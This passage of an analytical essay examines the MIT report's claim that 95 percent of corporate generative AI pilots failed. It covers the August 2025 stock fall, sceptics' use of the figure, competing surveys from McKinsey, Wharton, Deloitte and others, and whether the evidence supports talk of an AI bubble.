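Of these, the speech fits Tuesday's pattern worst. Fear of higher rates would normally push bond yields up and hurt property companies and utilities. But the yield on ten-year government bonds fell from 4.34 to 4.30 percent, and those two sectors did better than the market. Investors seem to have been selling AI shares in particular, or whichever shares had risen most. In August 2025 these were largely the same shares, so the two motives are hard to tell apart.

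UBS also listed a Reuters report that the US government might take stakes in more chipmakers. Reuters published it late on Tuesday, so it cannot have contributed much to that day's losses.

Better data could help explain why the shares fell. Minute-by-minute prices would show whether Palantir's shares dropped when Left's criticism appeared and whether those of other AI companies followed. Comparing many companies whose shares had previously risen by similar amounts could show whether those most dependent on corporate spending on generative AI fell further. If they did, worry about returns on AI probably played a part, though Altman's warning could have produced the same pattern. Isolating the report's effect would require messages or interviews from that Tuesday showing what investors had read before they sold. Nobody appears to have published an analysis of this kind.

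Kahn offered the most plausible explanation available, arguing that investors were "actively looking for reasons to bail" and seized on the headlines about Altman and MIT. Earlier surveys had not moved markets, although the consultancy Capgemini had found in 2023 that 88 percent of AI pilots never reached production. If Kahn is right, the report gave nervous investors a reason to sell, and other bad news might have had the same effect. Axios made a similar point at the time, writing that "one thing" could easily shake investors given the long rally, the approaching speech and the usual late-summer volatility.

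The size of the fall also deserves some perspective. Tuesday's was the Nasdaq's largest one-day loss since 1 August, less than three weeks earlier.

### The claim in 2026

Werbach and Raynovich published rebuttals in August 2025, and Wiblin's video followed in April 2026, but the claim about pilots still appeared afterwards. James (2026) repeated it on the website Space Daily on 28 July 2026, in *An MIT study found 95 percent of corporate generative AI pilots delivered*.

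The James article was more careful than most of the original coverage. It correctly reports the sample and the 67 and 33 percent figures for purchased and internal tools. It also warns that the report is "not settled evidence" and had no peer review. But it mentions none of the critics and omits that most organizations in the report's chart had never piloted a task-specific tool.

The line under the headline is in the present tense, "Companies are spending billions on generative AI pilots that generate nothing", but the research had ended 13 months earlier, in June 2025. James gives those dates in an italic note but doesn't discuss whether newer AI models might have changed the result.

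## Does the claim show that generative AI is overhyped?

Sceptics took up the 95 percent claim within days of *Fortune*'s article, and many readers probably saw it as proof that vendors had sold companies a technology that doesn't work. But the best-known sceptics didn't rely on it much.

### What sceptics took from the report

Ed Zitron, who writes the technology newsletter *Where's Your Ed At*, discussed the report in *How to argue with an AI booster* (2025), a guide for fellow sceptics. He called it "actually grimmer than Fortune made it sound" because it described organizations with zero return, not just failing pilots. He reprinted its box of five myths about generative AI in business and concluded that companies had already tried the technology "and it isn't working".

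His summary overstates the report. He wrote that "AI isn't replacing anyone", but Challapally and colleagues put AI-related layoffs at 5 to 20 percent of customer-support and administrative-processing work in the affected companies. The summary also omits the employees who used chatbots daily through personal accounts, which suggests that the tools were of some use to them.

Zitron's *AI Bubble 2027* (2025) opens with the zero-return figure, but its argument is financial. Zitron expected the bubble to burst through slower growth at Nvidia, a shortage of venture capital, spending cuts by the largest technology companies, and the collapse of OpenAI, Anthropic or the data-centre company CoreWeave. None of these depends directly on how many pilots succeed.

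By June 2026 Zitron was arguing mainly from customers' AI bills. In *AI Doesn't Have ROI*, he cites Uber, whose technology chief said the company had used up its annual AI budget in four months. He also writes that "nobody can actually measure the ROI of AI". If that is true, nobody could have measured a zero return for 95 percent of organizations either.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, argued in *Is this the moment when the Generative AI bubble finally deflates?* (20 August 2025) that the technical foundations had never justified the hype, that OpenAI's GPT-5 had fallen far short of Sam Altman's promises, and that the economics made little sense. The piece doesn't mention the MIT report. Lichtenberg (2025), in *'It's almost tragic'*, a *Fortune* article based on an interview with Marcus, included the 95 percent figure in the introduction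 but wrote that Marcus blamed the fall in share prices on GPT-5 "above all".

Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, two academic critics of AI, host the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. Its newsletter post *"AI" skepticism went mainstream this week* (2025) mentioned the claim in one sentence as a sign that opinion was turning, and repeated the common confusion between pilots and organizations.

For these writers the number was an illustration. To carry the conclusion by itself, it would need an argument with four premises:

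1. Almost no company that tried generative AI gained from it.
2. The technology is to blame, not the way companies used it.
3. The results of early 2025 still hold.
4. If buyers gain little, investment in AI is a bubble.

### How many companies gained

The consulting firm McKinsey ran a survey from 25 June to 29 July 2025, just as the MIT team finished its research. Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues (2025) reported that 39 percent of respondents saw some effect of AI on their organization's EBIT (earnings before interest and taxes, roughly operating profit). That is almost eight times the MIT report's 5 percent, and the studies were too close in time for changes between them to explain the difference.

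A year later the share was 37 percent, according to *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 1,719 people, 1,521 of them at organizations that used AI regularly. Only 6 percent of respondents at AI-using organizations were "high performers", who attributed at least 5 percent of EBIT to AI and called its value "significant". That 6 percent is very close to the 5 percent success rate implied by the MIT claim.

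Other questions in the same questionnaire, about different kinds of benefit, gave shares much higher than 6 percent. Among respondents whose organizations used AI to manage supply chains, 41 percent reported lower costs there, although most of those put the saving at 10 percent or less. Among people who used AI in their own jobs, 80 percent said it had made them more productive.

McKinsey's figures are also weak evidence because they record what people believe about their employers. More than a quarter of the respondents who described their own use of AI were middle managers or more junior staff, who may not know how AI affects operating profit. The questions also cover AI in general, including older kinds that predict or classify, so the answers are only indirect evidence about the MIT claim.

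Other surveys differ even more. *Accountable Acceleration* (Korst, Puntoni and Tambe, 2025), a study by the Wharton School and the research firm GBK Collective, surveyed about 800 decision-makers at US companies on returns from generative AI. Commentators used the result to rebut the MIT report. S&P Global Market Intelligence asked companies in 2025 about abandoned projects, and the advisory firm ISG followed individual uses of AI. Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) asked 3,235 business and technology leaders in 24 countries how many of their pilots had reached production.

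| Survey | Share of what | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Singla and colleagues, 2025 | Respondents | 39% report some effect on operating profit |
| Tinkoff and colleagues, 2026 | Respondents | 37% report some effect, 6% a large one |
| Wharton and GBK, 2025 | US decision-makers | 74% report a positive return |
| S&P Global, 2025 | Companies | 42% abandoned most of their AI initiatives |
| ISG, 2025 | Uses of AI | 31% reached full production |
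| Deloitte, 2026 | Companies | 25% moved at least 40% of pilots into production |

The figures from S&P Global, ISG and Deloitte measure how far projects got, not their financial returns, and a project can reach production and still lose money.

Wharton's 74 percent and McKinsey's 39 percent both come from mid-2025, but Wharton's figure concerns the return on AI spending, while McKinsey's concerns the effect on company-wide profit. If a company with $1 billion in annual profit spends $100,000 on a tool that saves $200,000, the return is excellent, but the company's profit barely changes. Wharton's respondents also included many people who choose or pay for these tools, which gives them a reason to judge the tools favorably.

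Deloitte's result is particularly easy to misread because the 25 percent is a share of companies, not of pilots. The success rate for pilots could be much lower or higher. If a quarter of the companies moved exactly 40 percent of their pilots into production and the others moved none, the average company's rate would be 10 percent. If that quarter moved all of their pilots and the others moved just under 40 percent, the average would be almost 55 percent. Kahn made this kind of mistake by reporting S&P Global's 42 percent as the share of pilots that companies abandoned.

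The best evidence for the sceptics comes from a survey by economists. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 percent of firms used AI, but more than 80 percent reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Even if all of the 30 percent that didn't use AI reported no effect, so did at least 50 of the 70 percent that did, or about 71 percent of users. That is a poor result for a technology with such high expectations, but well below 95 percent.

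So the premise is false as worded. But there is good evidence, apart from the MIT report, for the weaker claim that few companies had seen a *large* effect on their results by mid-2026.

### Whether the technology was to blame

Challapally and colleagues call it a myth that model quality holds AI back, and write that the divide "seems to be determined by approach". But poor output quality ranked second among the barriers their respondents rated. The scores record how often people met a barrier, not how much harm it did, so they can't show whether poor output caused more projects to fail than, say, weak support from executives.

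The report contains better evidence that generative AI is not overhyped. Users preferred ChatGPT to their employer's AI tools even when the two used similar models, partly because "the answers are better". If a model gives good answers in one product and poor ones in another, the second product is probably badly designed or lacks the information it needs. That would mean the model isn't at fault, but a company that paid for the second product still bought technology that didn't work well.

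Zitron makes a more serious objection in *How to argue with an AI booster*, where he tells those who blamed the learning gap on users that the gap is in the products: "This isn't something you learn your way out of." He reads the report correctly here, although he misquotes its "fundamental learning gap" as a "fundamental gap".

"The GenAI Divide" partly supports his view. It calls the gap "structural" and says that "GenAI lacks memory and adaptability". That sounds like a technical limit, which is hard to reconcile with the report's view that success depends on approach.

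Using a language model doesn't normally change what it learned in training, so the model won't learn a client's preferences by itself. But a product can store those preferences and supply them with each new request. Challapally and colleagues noted that ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot were starting to include such memory in 2025. A sceptic can therefore fairly criticise the products of early 2025, but the learning gap doesn't show that generative AI in general can't do the work.

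Evidence also suggests that companies' choices matter. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, nearly three-quarters of high performers had fundamentally redesigned how work was done because of AI, compared with a quarter of the others. High performers were also twice as likely to have defined processes for measuring AI's effect. Both groups could buy much the same technology. These are only correlations, though, and companies may redesign their work because they already profit from AI. McKinsey also sells advice on this kind of redesign.

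### Whether the results of early 2025 still hold

The case that generative AI is overhyped rests largely on two McKinsey surveys. Between the 2025 and 2026 surveys, the share of respondents whose organizations were scaling AI across the business rose from 38 to 44 percent. At organizations with at least $1 billion in revenue, the share scaling AI agents rose from 27 to 40 percent. But the share reporting any effect on profit went from 39 to 37 percent. If both surveys were random samples, the margin of error on that change would be about three points, so the data rule out a large increase but not a very small one.

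This is a problem for the MIT report as well as for AI's promoters. "The GenAI Divide" predicted that agents would close the learning gap, and large companies did adopt more agents, but the share of companies with a gain in profit didn't grow. This is also some evidence that model quality wasn't the main obstacle in 2025. If it had been, better models would probably have raised the share by 2026.

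The flat share may still hide progress. A company whose gain grew from 1 to 4 percent of profit counts the same in both surveys. Operating costs also reduce profit, and a fifth of respondents said that these costs had led their organization to limit its use of AI. Michael Chui of McKinsey noted that the price per token (the small unit of text by which vendors charge) had fallen, but customers' use had grown even faster. The 2026 survey closed on 8 June, so it can't reflect models released later that year. Companies may also need more than a year to reorganize around a new tool.

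Some of the MIT report's findings were out of date by 2026. The report advised companies to buy AI tools instead of building them, but in a 2026 McKinsey survey, 32 percent of respondents said their organization had decided against buying at least one software product because it could build the same thing with coding agents.

The sceptics' complaints have changed too. The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* (2026) compares Zitron's articles and finds that in 2024 he quoted many businesses that barely used AI and expected little from it. In June 2026 he quoted businesses that used so much AI that they had trouble with the bills. A study of early 2025 therefore describes a different situation, though heavy use doesn't prove a return, since some managers had ordered staff to use AI as much as possible.

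Data on adoption can also go out of date quickly. In November 2025 The Economist's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated from US Census Bureau data that the employment-weighted share of Americans using AI at work had fallen by one percentage point to 11 percent, and called demand "surprisingly flimsy". In December 2026 *Fortune*'s *Goldman crunches the layoff math* reported Census figures showing that a quarter of US businesses used AI. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the second counts businesses without weighting them by employment, but the decline doesn't seem to have lasted.

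### From poor returns to a bubble

In a bubble, investors pay more for an asset than its future earnings can justify. Storm (2025), in *The AI Bubble and the U.S. Economy*, argues that the investment boom depends on the belief that AI will make firms much more productive and so more profitable, and that the evidence increasingly suggests generative AI is failing to do this. If he is right, customers will eventually stop paying for AI, and vendors' revenue and then share prices will fall.

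Each step can fail or take years. Buyers may earn no extra profit from a useful tool, because if all their competitors adopt it, they may have to pass the savings on to customers. They would still have to keep paying for the tool to stay competitive. Buyers may also keep spending in the hope of later gains. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 60 percent of respondents expected their organization to increase its investment in AI over the next year, while 37 percent saw any effect on profit.

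Vendors' revenue has so far held up. Fortune's *Is the AI bubble about to burst?* (2025), which called the MIT headline "somewhat misleading", found no sign that September that corporate customers were pulling back from the big cloud companies. In the first quarter of 2026, Google's cloud business grew 63 percent and Amazon's 28 percent, according to The Next Web's *McKinsey's new AI report argues the productivity payoff is real but conditional* (2026). But AI developers are also large cloud customers, so some of that growth comes from investors' money rather than demand from ordinary companies. The Next Web also put the five biggest spenders' planned capital investment for 2026 at more than $650 billion, and argued that only productivity gains that buyers had not yet seen could justify it.

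In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu uses vendors' financial results to argue against Zitron, who described Meta as "kind of a dying company" in November 2024. Meta's revenue grew 22 percent in 2025 and 30 percent in the first half of 2026. This growth refutes the remark, but it is weak evidence of returns on generative AI, because the figures cover the whole company and most of Meta's revenue comes from advertising.

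The strongest arguments that AI shares were overpriced rested on revenue and earnings, and did not depend on how many pilots succeeded. Lichtenberg reports a rough calculation by Marcus, who took OpenAI's $1 billion of revenue in July 2025, guessed that the company had half the market, and estimated the whole sector's revenue at about $25 billion a year. Investors valued nearly 500 private AI companies at $2.7 trillion, or 108 times that revenue. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, compared share prices with expected earnings and concluded that the ten largest companies in the S&P 500 were more overvalued than their counterparts in the 1990s. Both arguments could prove wrong if earnings grew fast enough, even if few pilots had succeeded.

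Events have not followed Zitron's forecast. In *AI Bubble 2027* he wrote that going public would be "nigh-on impossible" for OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, in the largest share offering on record, and ended its first day worth about $1.75 trillion, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. Two days earlier Nvidia announced quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, double the figure a year before, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct*. Neither event proves that the share prices are right, since a bubble would also have eager buyers.

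A bubble wouldn't make the technology worthless. John Thornhill of the *Financial Times*, whom Lichtenberg cites, argued that railways and the internet both went through a crash and then brought lasting benefits. Zitron rejects the comparison, arguing that cheap fibre-optic cable was useful after the dot-com crash, whereas AI data centres remain expensive to run and have few other uses. His objection is reasonable for the buildings and chips, but trained models and the software around them could also survive a crash.

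### What companies expected

Comparing what people expected from AI with what happened is a more direct way to look for hype. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32 percent of respondents at organizations using AI expected it to reduce their workforce over the following year. In 2026, only 14 percent reported such a reduction. The 552 people who answered both surveys showed the same pattern, so a change in who responded doesn't explain the gap.

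Respondents had therefore greatly overestimated AI's short-term effect on jobs, and in 2026 an even larger share, 39 percent, expected cuts in the year ahead. Headcount is an imperfect measure of what AI can do, because a company may use the time it saves to produce more with the same staff. But their overestimate is better evidence than the 95 percent figure for the narrow claim that companies expected too much too soon.
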